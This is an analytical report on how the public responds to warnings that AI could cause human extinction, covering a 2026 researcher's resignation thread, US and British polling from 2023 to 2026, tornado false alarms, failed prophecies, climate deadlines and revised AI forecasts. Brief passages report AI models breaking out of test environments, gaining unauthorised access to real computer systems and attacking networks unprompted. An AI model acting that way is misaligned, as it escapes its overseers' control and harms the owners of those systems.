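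The joke about emails also leaves out that a business choosing software wants it to be controllable as well as powerful, and Hubinger had just said that his own company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Newport reported that Marcus responded to the companies' conduct by calling for a boycott of their consumer products. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, was suspicious of the executives but acknowledged that AI shares had fallen in the days after the warnings. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is only slight evidence against the theory. Researchers could test it properly by showing an extinction warning to some investors or software buyers but not others, and asking both groups how much they would pay.

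### The charge that warnings hide present harms

In the week after Coxon resigned, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development. Lennard thinks the executives' motives matter less than their failure to address the harms AI already causes, which she says talk of existential risk conveniently lets them avoid. She also finds it suspicious that the calls came as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Ball adds that the industry has been allowed to decide what the debate is about.

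Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that extinction warnings make people care less about present harms. To test whether the warnings reduce the attention newspapers and legislatures give those harms, researchers would have to count stories and debates about data centres or biased software before and after 8 September, and compare the change with other months.

Lichtenberg's account suggests that the two kinds of concern may have helped each other. He thinks the thread did well partly because people were already angry about data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey he cites, 64% of respondents said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. If he is right, concern about present harms helped the extinction warning find an audience. Neither he nor Lennard has data on whether the warning then took attention away from those harms.

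### Why this warning spread further

Researchers had resigned from the same companies with public warnings before. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's thread with two of them.

| | Jan Leike, May 2024 | Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Jacob Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Work | Led research on controlling superintelligence | Led research on safeguards | Pretraining |
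| Typical words | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | AI "could kill us all" |
| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million | 169 million |
| Public opinion on data centres | Barely a political issue | Turning against them | Mostly opposed |

All three were insiders and Coxon was the least senior, so being an insider cannot explain the difference. His plain wording may have helped. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but the sentence he quotes is about a company's priorities and does not mention anyone dying. Sharma's letter had footnotes and ended with a poem, and PC Gamer mocked it. Nobody has tested the three texts against each other, so it is only a guess that plain wording mattered.

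The explanation paddo prefers for the thread's popularity is confirmation by colleagues. Their replies are well documented, and Hubinger's alone had tens of millions of views. But paddo exaggerates in saying that earlier resignations met with silence. Altman publicly agreed with Leike and said OpenAI had a lot more to do, though he didn't mention extinction. It is also unclear whether the thread became popular before or after colleagues confirmed it. Minute-by-minute view counts would show whether its views grew faster after Hubinger's reply, but only X has them.

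Recent events probably made the warning more believable. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart that summer, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Yudkowsky and Soares date the first escapes at OpenAI to May and the attacks on other companies to July. Engagious's focus groups also took catastrophe more seriously after the Hugging Face attack. However, they do not show how much of the thread's audience was due to the incidents.

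Coxon also had help with publicity. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared it within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, sees "what appears to be a coordinated effort". Arranging coverage with a newspaper is an ordinary way to release news, and it has no bearing on whether Hubinger and Marks meant what they wrote. The arrangement may explain why the thread spread quickly at first, but many better-prepared announcements attract little attention.

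Lichtenberg offers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. Small accidents early on, such as who shares a post first, can then greatly affect how many people the claim reaches. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead called the episode a preference cascade, in which people admit to a belief they already held once they see others do so. His explanation fits the AI employees better than the public, many of whom had never considered the question.

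These causes all came together in the same week, and there has been only one such episode, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The thread does show that the public will not always ignore talk of extinction. But its view count doesn't measure how many people believed Coxon, and polls taken afterwards are better evidence of that.

The size of the audience is also no reason to think Coxon was right. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) recalls telling a room full of students, as a prank, that a virus was spreading through their computers. They screamed, pulled out cables and ran, and he could not calm them down. Cantrill knew his alarm was false, whereas Coxon by all accounts believed his, but listeners cannot tell the difference from how fast an alarm spreads.

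## Opinion polls on extinction by AI, 2023 to 2026

Pollsters have asked Americans about extinction by AI since 2023, with very different results. In 2023 alone, 4% of Americans picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, but at least three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans believed it could someday threaten humanity's existence. A difference between two polls is therefore weak evidence that opinion has changed, unless the pollsters used the same wording.

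### How wording changes the figure

On 3 April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, the polling company YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 American adults. It asked how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that "AI will cause the end of the human race on ...". Of those surveyed, 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%.

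The survey might have led people towards that answer, because earlier questions had mentioned AI overtaking human intelligence and fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". On 7–11 April, YouGov ran a second survey, of 1,000 citizens. It first asked about extinction from any cause, left the pause until afterwards and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The total was again 46%.

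The word "concerned" is ambiguous, which is a bigger problem than the order of the questions. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that people might use it to mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could truthfully say they were very concerned.

Rethink Priorities asked separately about probability and worry in an April 2023 survey of 2,444 Americans, weighted to match the adult population. It found that 9% thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought so within 50 years. In daily life, 72% worried only a little or not at all about negative effects of AI of any kind. If both organisations' samples represent the country, at least 18% of Americans were "concerned" about AI ending the human race but did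 not worry much about AI in daily life (46 + 72 − 100).

| Question in 2023 | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? (Rethink Priorities) | Agree | 59% |
| How concerned are you about AI ending the human race? (YouGov) | Very or somewhat | 46% |
| How likely is AI to end the human race, with no time limit? (YouGov) | Very or somewhat | 44% |
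| How much do you worry about AI's negative effects in daily life? (Rethink Priorities) | A fair amount or more | 28% |
| How likely is extinction by AI within 50 years? (Rethink Priorities) | At least moderately | 22% |
| How likely is extinction by AI within ten years? (Rethink Priorities) | At least moderately | 9% |
| Which of these causes is most likely to make humans extinct? (Rethink Priorities) | AI | 4% |

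Rethink Priorities asked the same people about extinction within 50 years and within ten, and the share was less than half as large for the ten-year deadline. Many of the warnings since then have been about the next few years, so the 9% is a better baseline for them than the 46%.

Naming a cause also raises the share of people who report concern. In YouGov's second survey, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race should also be concerned about it ending at all. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1983. Some of the reported concern about AI may likewise come from naming AI in the question.

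Wording had less effect on answers about policy. YouGov randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the open letter's argument and 60% with arguments from both sides. Rethink Priorities found 51% support when it told respondents that some technology leaders favoured a pause and others did not.

### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

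The 59% in the table is the share who agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement; 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities asked a new sample for their reasons. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of about 340 people who disagreed, some under more than one heading.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
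| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Fewer than a quarter said outright that AI would not cause extinction. The most common objection was to the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One person wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad", and others thought climate change was more urgent. People who object to the comparison may still want governments to reduce the risk, so the 26% probably overstates how many Americans dismissed the danger altogether. The comparison gave the statement authority with some readers but seems to have put others off, although nobody tested a version without it.

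Those who said "not yet" often thought this was reason enough to ignore the problem. One had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and noted that people were still here 39 years later. Another could not get Siri to take dictation properly. This objection and the belief that programs only do what people program them to do have both become harder to defend, because AI systems have improved enormously since 2023 and some have attacked real computer networks without being told to. Rethink Priorities could repeat the exercise now to find out whether people have dropped these objections or replaced them.

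### The same question over three years

YouGov has kept asking its April 2023 question, which makes its polls the most useful series on extinction. The table draws on YouGov's published results for November 2023, MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* and a YouGov article (2025).

| Date | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
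| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, too much to be sampling error. The Center for AI Safety published its statement during that period, and newspapers around the world covered it. If the statement raised concern, the effect had apparently faded or been offset within 18 months.

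The figure was still 37% in March 2025, then rose six points by June. YouGov gives a margin of error of about four points for the June survey. If the March survey had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is nearly six points, so that rise alone is barely distinguishable from chance. The late-2024 figure was as low as the one in March, which makes the rise more convincing.

By 2026 the trend differed between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If about a quarter of American adults are liberals, their 19-point rise would add only about five points to the national figure.

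Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans a broader question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, including the one in June 2026. Liberals' growing fear of extinction is therefore not simply part of a national turn against AI, at least on Pew's measure.

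YouGov (2023) recorded a similar jump in Britain. It had asked people for six years to name the top threats to human survival, and in 2023 the share who named AI suddenly rose by ten points. The survey followed both the spread of ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement, so either could have caused the rise.

### The growing political difference

In 2023, Americans' views on extinction by AI differed far more by age than by politics. YouGov's second April survey found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Liberals and conservatives were three points apart. In a YouGov survey that August, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to *Poll* (2023), a report by the Miami radio station WIOD.

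The partisan division seems to be recent. Clearer Thinking, which studies reasoning and behaviour, found in data from October 2025 that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. YouGov (2026) reported that by February 2026, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI. In mid-September, a YouGov poll for *The Economist* found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

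Some questions make Republicans seem more worried about AI than Democrats. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 18% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. This is poor evidence that Democrats feared AI less, because they had less room for it on their lists. 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

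President Trump has dismissed the warnings, which may have discouraged his supporters from believing them. Liberals may also have become more suspicious of AI because of who runs the AI companies or backs them in Washington. The YouGov series is compatible with both explanations, but less compatible with the idea that everyone heard the same warnings and reacted the same way.

The gap is still smaller than on many political issues. In a *Politico* poll in September 2026, 60% of Trump's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's. Republicans still worry about the danger, and the main change since 2023 is that liberals now worry about it more.

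### Polls after the September 2026 warnings

Four American polls appeared in the three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The London firm Public First carried out one online for *Politico* (Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). The others were by CBS News, by YouGov for *The Economist* (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026), and by Quinnipiac University (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

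| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Politico*, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News, published 18 September | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most Americans worried |
| *Economist*/YouGov, 18–21 September | How serious AI's risks are | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
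| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

Quinnipiac's total of 73% is the highest, but it is not directly comparable with YouGov's 46% from 2023. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, a description that fits almost anything powerful. Quinnipiac's question also covered threats that don't involve a machine with goals of its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

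*Politico*'s 17% is more striking, because "almost certain" is a stronger belief than most worried AI researchers hold. But the question had no deadline, and some people may have chosen the top of the scale to express strong feeling rather than a probability. A follow-up question asking for a percentage would help separate the two groups.

In the same poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought they wanted to make their products look powerful or important. But Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can believe an executive's warning and distrust him more because he keeps building the technology he warns about.

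On 10 September, YouGov (2026) asked people in Britain whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably choose either answer. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry after that week's warnings, but "impact" covers jobs, children and other concerns as well as extinction.

### Whether the warnings caused the rise

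The rise in concern between March and June 2025 came before Coxon's resignation and the AI incidents of July 2026, so neither could have caused it. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, but few Americans can have read it by June, and there was much other AI news in those months.

Fear of job losses is a plausible alternative explanation. Pew found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) put the figure at 70% in March. People who expect AI to ruin the economy might well become more willing to believe that it will cause even greater harm.

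But workers' fears for themselves have barely changed. In July 2023, 35% were concerned that AI would cost them their job, hours or pay, and YouGov (2026) found 36% in a survey of 1,099 Americans from 31 March to 2 April 2026. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while concern about extinction was rising, then rose to 41% by April 2026. Job fears may have contributed to the later rise in concern about extinction, but they don't explain the earlier one well.

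A general dislike of AI fits the 2025 figures better. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. People who come to dislike AI may answer every question about it more pessimistically, including questions about extinction. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes toward AI had worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement.

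The July incidents may have made people more worried in 2026, as they did in Engagious's focus groups. If so, conservatives' concern should have risen too, unless the president's reassurances cancelled the effect. The warnings may also have raised concern, but they reached both liberals and conservatives, and only liberals became more concerned. Perhaps liberals heard more of them or trusted the speakers more.

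In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac described this as little changed since March, although the July incidents and Coxon's thread had come in between. However, people could have become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to harm their daily lives, and YouGov described concerns about AI as "rising quickly" in September.

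A better test would ask the same questions just before and just after a warning. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,559 Americans on 25–27 July, six weeks before Coxon resigned, and included questions about AI. If YouGov repeated any of those questions in September, the results would narrow the period in which opinion changed. But details of the July incidents were still emerging, so the incidents could also explain a change. Two surveys of about 1,000 people each also cannot reliably detect a shift of less than about five points.

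Pollsters can learn more by interviewing the same people twice. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,241 Americans in February and March and again in June and July, keeping 93% of its earlier respondents. In another round in the autumn, pollsters could ask whether people had heard of the resignation.

In an invented example, concern rises from 45% to 55% among people who heard of the warning and from 40% to 46% among people who did not. Both groups experienced the incidents, the election campaign and the news about jobs, which could explain six points of the rise in each group. The warning would then account for the other four points in the first group. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful because people who follow AI news closely will also have heard more about the incidents. Only random assignment would remove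 that problem, and it is impossible with a national news story.

The September warnings may have increased concern, but polls have not shown by how much. Concern fell in 2023 and 2024, so any increase may not last.

### Low priority, even among believers

The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

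Of the 27% of respondents who thought extinction likely, about 7% named AI (about 2% of all respondents), compared with about 5% of the 73% who did not think it likely (about 4% of all respondents). These figures are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or close to zero. Either way, expecting AI to end humanity seems to make people hardly more likely to treat it as a leading political issue.

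"Don't care" is a harsh description of these voters. Someone with only two choices may pick rent and health care because they need both this month. They may also doubt that any politician can do much about AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March 2026, 33% considered both parties inadequate on AI and 24% saw little difference between them (The Washington Times, 2026). Even a voter who cares deeply about extinction has little reason to base a vote on it if neither party offers a better policy.

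Others may answer "likely" without having thought much about it. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that expecting more harm than good from AI was more strongly linked to everyday worry than expecting extinction was. It suggested that people find losing a job easier to imagine than extinction, and that they dwell on job loss because they might be able to adapt to it.

Jain, who directs *The Argument*'s political data, thinks the danger will remain theoretical for voters until they see it affect their own lives. He compares it with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls showed beforehand that ending it was unpopular, but not how much doing so would hurt Republicans in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI important to voters. The comparison with *Roe* is reasonable, but abortion had been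 a leading political issue for decades. The poll also came before the July incidents and Coxon's resignation, so the figure for AI may now be higher than 6%.

### Support for policies

Large majorities support regulating AI, including many people who do not expect extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 75% wanted more regulation and only 4% wanted less. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June in which majorities of both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little.

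It is easy to agree to an off switch when the question mentions no drawback. Quinnipiac's question did mention one, and 86% still said they would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Support for safety rules therefore does not seem to depend on people thinking the rules have no drawbacks. Opinions on how to regulate are less settled. When YouGov asked whether the federal government should stop states from passing their own AI laws, 31% supported this, 40% opposed it and 30% were not sure.

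Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternatives offered. *Politico*'s pollsters offered two options, and 48% chose a pause on the grounds that AI was already "good enough", while 31% preferred continued development. Quinnipiac offered four, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Evidently, many people who choose a pause over continued development would prefer a slowdown if offered one. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) similarly reports that 64% told the polling centre AP-NORC in October that AI was developing too fast.

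Some people who see the danger do not support a pause. In the *Politico* poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity and 48% favoured pausing, so at least 15% of Americans saw the risk but did not choose a pause. The minimum is 16% among Trump voters and 12% among Harris voters. Some of these people may fear that China would continue developing AI anyway, or hope that advanced AI will cure diseases. Others might consider a moderate risk acceptable.

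### Whether people who expect disaster act differently

People who fear AI do not seem to avoid using it. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In the late-2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall.

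Age may explain some of this, since young people use AI more and worry more about extinction. Using AI might also convince people that it is powerful. Neither explanation supports the idea that fear keeps people away from chatbots. Refusing to use a chatbot would do almost nothing to prevent extinction, so people who use one while saying they fear extinction are not necessarily insincere.

AI use has grown over the same years that liberals have become more concerned. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27% in the year to March 2026. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, and 27% expected a negative one.

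Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that people who thought extinction by AI within 50 years was more likely were also more likely to support a pause in AI development. The link between expecting extinction and supporting a federal regulator was weaker and less reliable. Both findings relate answers within the same survey, and a person can support a pause without giving up any time or money for it.

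To find out whether people who expect extinction behave differently, a pollster would have to ask about specific acts, such as writing to a legislator or giving money to a campaign in the past year. The pollster would also have to compare them with others of the same age, education and party, since politically active people may hold more opinions about AI. Even then, some respondents would claim to have written letters they never sent. Campaign groups could check part of this against their own records of how many people have used their websites to contact a legislator and how many have done so more than once.

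## What happens when a predicted date passes

A 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities showed that fewer people believe a warning that AI will cause extinction "within a few years" than one that gives a distant date. The nearer date may also pass with everyone still alive. Nobody knows yet how much that would reduce trust in AI warnings, but researchers have studied what followed false tornado warnings, failed prophecies and climate deadlines.

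### False alarms about the weather

American forecasters issue a tornado warning for a particular area and period. If no tornado touches down there in that time, they count a false alarm, and they judge their own performance partly by the false alarm ratio:

false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct warnings)

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) report in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that about 74% of tornado warnings nationwide were false alarms over a five-year period. If people start to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms, like the villagers in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, a rate that high should lead to more deaths.

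*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004 and found signs that false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, it estimated 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries, other things being equal. But the study counted casualties and had no data on what people did when they heard a warning.

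Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 people by telephone in counties with a recent tornado or tornado warning, usually within a few weeks of the event. For every ten-point increase in a county's false alarm ratio, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

The people interviewed hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. About 65% rated them very rare (1 or 2 on a ten-point scale), although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most areas. People's estimates of how common false alarms were did not predict what they did. Perhaps people grow less cautious without keeping count, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some other way. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part.

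Other results are mixed. Most older research on hurricanes and floods found no cry-wolf effect. Later surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States also found no link between the share of warnings in a county that were actually false alarms and whether people protected themselves.

An experiment can rule out differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had 354 participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Raising the share of false alarms from 64% to 68% made participants trust the advice less and follow it less often. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the effect was moderate, and people trusted and followed warnings more when they included a probability. This supports saying "10%"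 instead of "soon", provided that journalists report the number.

A false alarm can matter more when acting on it is a nuisance. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where residents stopped evacuating after repeated false alarms. Someone who gave up a career because of an AI warning would have lost far more than someone who lost an evening to an evacuation.

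Tornado warnings prove correct about a quarter of the time, and people can then see the damage. An AI forecaster who misses a date for extinction has no such earlier successes to point to. But people do not always blame the forecaster. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, including a few who spoke of lies. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about their errors, since this can limit scepticism.

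### Groups whose prophecy failed

The best-known study of a missed date suggests that believers become more committed. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group, posing as believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that members showed little interest in recruits before the date but eagerly sought publicity after it. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can reduce the discomfort by persuading others that it was true.

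Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had published her prophecy in a UFO magazine, and Martin had clashed with the police over her work with high-school students. Three days before the predicted flood, Riecken, one of the psychologists, noted "a great deal of proselytizing."

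The group broke up soon after the date passed. Martin told another UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on to teach new followers for decades, and Kelly found no defence of the prediction in the 24 volumes of Martin's teachings.

The psychologists also influenced the group they were observing. Members took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When no saucer came, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then returned and declared that his doubts were gone. The message that became the book's main evidence came only after this. In it, Martin wrote that the group had spread so much light that the flood was cancelled. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the psychologists and their paid observers made up about a third of the group.

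The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting seemed a bit narrow, and Kelly might have paid more attention to how Martin, Laughead and Laughead's wife became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly argues in his article that a general belief in UFOs does not count, because the 1956 book was about a specific prophecy. Similarly, nobody expected William Miller's followers to abandon Christianity when Christ did not return in 1844. Both points can be true. Kelly's evidence about the group is strong, but one badly conducted study does not refute cognitive dissonance, which psychologists have tested in many other ways.

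Studies of other groups give little support to the 1956 account. Kelly cites studies of Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses in which a failed date did not increase recruiting and sometimes reduced it. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), he argues that groups most often end after a failed prophecy, and that earlier scholars missed this because groups that survive are easier to study. He also finds that groups do better when they base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than on one person's revelations.

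The dispute matters to people who write about AI risk. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a forum post about Kelly's article, points out that an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky relied on the 1956 book. The essay argues that when a belief suffers a setback, the moderates leave first and the remaining group is more extreme.

If AI warnings follow the pattern Kelly describes, the movement would lose supporters after a missed date. But the argument that superintelligence is dangerous does not depend on a particular year, so someone could drop the date and keep the belief without deceiving themselves. All these studies also concern believers, not bystanders such as the local children who gathered outside Martin's house at Christmas and shouted "Blast off", and most people who hear an AI warning are bystanders.

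### Twelve years to save the climate

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, published a report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. To stay within that limit with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Campaigners subtracted 2018 from 2030 and told the public they had 12 years left to avoid disaster. This slogan presented 2030 as a deadline for preventing catastrophe, although the IPCC had described only what it would take to meet one target.

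Wagner and Samaras argue in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* that the deadline is wrong in that nothing in the climate system changes abruptly in 2030, but right in that the decisions people make before then matter a great deal. The climate scientist Daniel Swain told InsideClimate News' *What Does ’12 Years to Act on Climate Change’ (Now 11 Years)* that no scientist claims there is a "magical threshold" between a habitable climate and an uninhabitable one. He added that the deadline might be too lenient, since parts of the system may already be at a tipping point. Myles Allen, who helped write the IPCC report, was blunter, as quoted in DanvilleSanRamon's *How much time do we have left* (2020): "Please stop saying something globally bad is going to happen in 2030."

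In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) asked the IPCC to openly challenge the deadline's credibility. They feared the deadline would alarm and polarise people, and that governments focused on one number would neglect justice and long-term costs.

A climate deadline has already passed. In 2017 *Three years to safeguard our climate*, an essay in *Nature* by seven prominent figures in climate policy, warned that the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable" if emissions were still rising or level after 2020. Three years later, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what people should do now that the targets had passed. Campaigners whose deadline has passed can say it is too late, which discourages action, or announce a new deadline, which invites people to doubt that one too.

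These are experts' arguments, and none of the experts measured whether people trusted climate scientists less afterwards. Belief in climate change was still high in the 63-country experiment, which took place after years of such deadlines. The deadlines could still have done harm, because belief might have been higher without them, and people who had stopped listening may have been less likely to volunteer.

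### How AI forecasters have moved their dates

The fullest public record of changing AI forecasts comes from two writers of *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the dates by which each of them saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they now define as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The earliest entries are reconstructions from looser statements.

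| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Over the whole record, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates both moved decades closer. In the nine months after publication, however, Kokotajlo's moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half, so someone who began following them in 2025 might conclude that doom is always a few years away. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues also moved their forecasts closer. In 2023, they gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

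Kokotajlo and Lifland's dates then moved closer again. The AI Futures Project introduced its April 2026 update with the words "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A later update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reports slightly earlier dates and estimates that AI is progressing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

Some news outlets presented the delay as a retraction. *Inc* wrote that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline, and the *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". Lifland and colleagues object that they were never confident about 2027. They add that several articles compared their old estimate of the most likely year with their new median estimate, which made the change look larger than it was. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* noted that the new forecast did not predict whether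 or when AI might destroy humanity.

The forecasters were partly responsible for the awkward headlines that appeared nine months after the scenario's publication, because they had put a year in its title. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which announced the scenario, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but people remember titles better than subtitles. A vaguer title would probably have attracted less attention at first.

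They have been unusually open about their errors. They published their old forecasts, corrected their model after an outside critic found mistakes in it, and graded the scenario's predictions. In the mid-2026 update they call public interest in AI their biggest miss, because the survey they chose to measure it showed no increase. They also acknowledge that China has not yet merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

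That update clarifies that the dates now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is reasonable, since a forecast of technology need not include a forecast of laws, but it makes the forecasts harder to test. If governments slow development down, a date that passes will no longer count against the forecast.

### Failed predictions, probabilities and averted disasters

A predicted date can pass without disaster because the forecaster was wrong, because the disaster was possible but never certain, or because people prevented it. The public may react to all three as false alarms.

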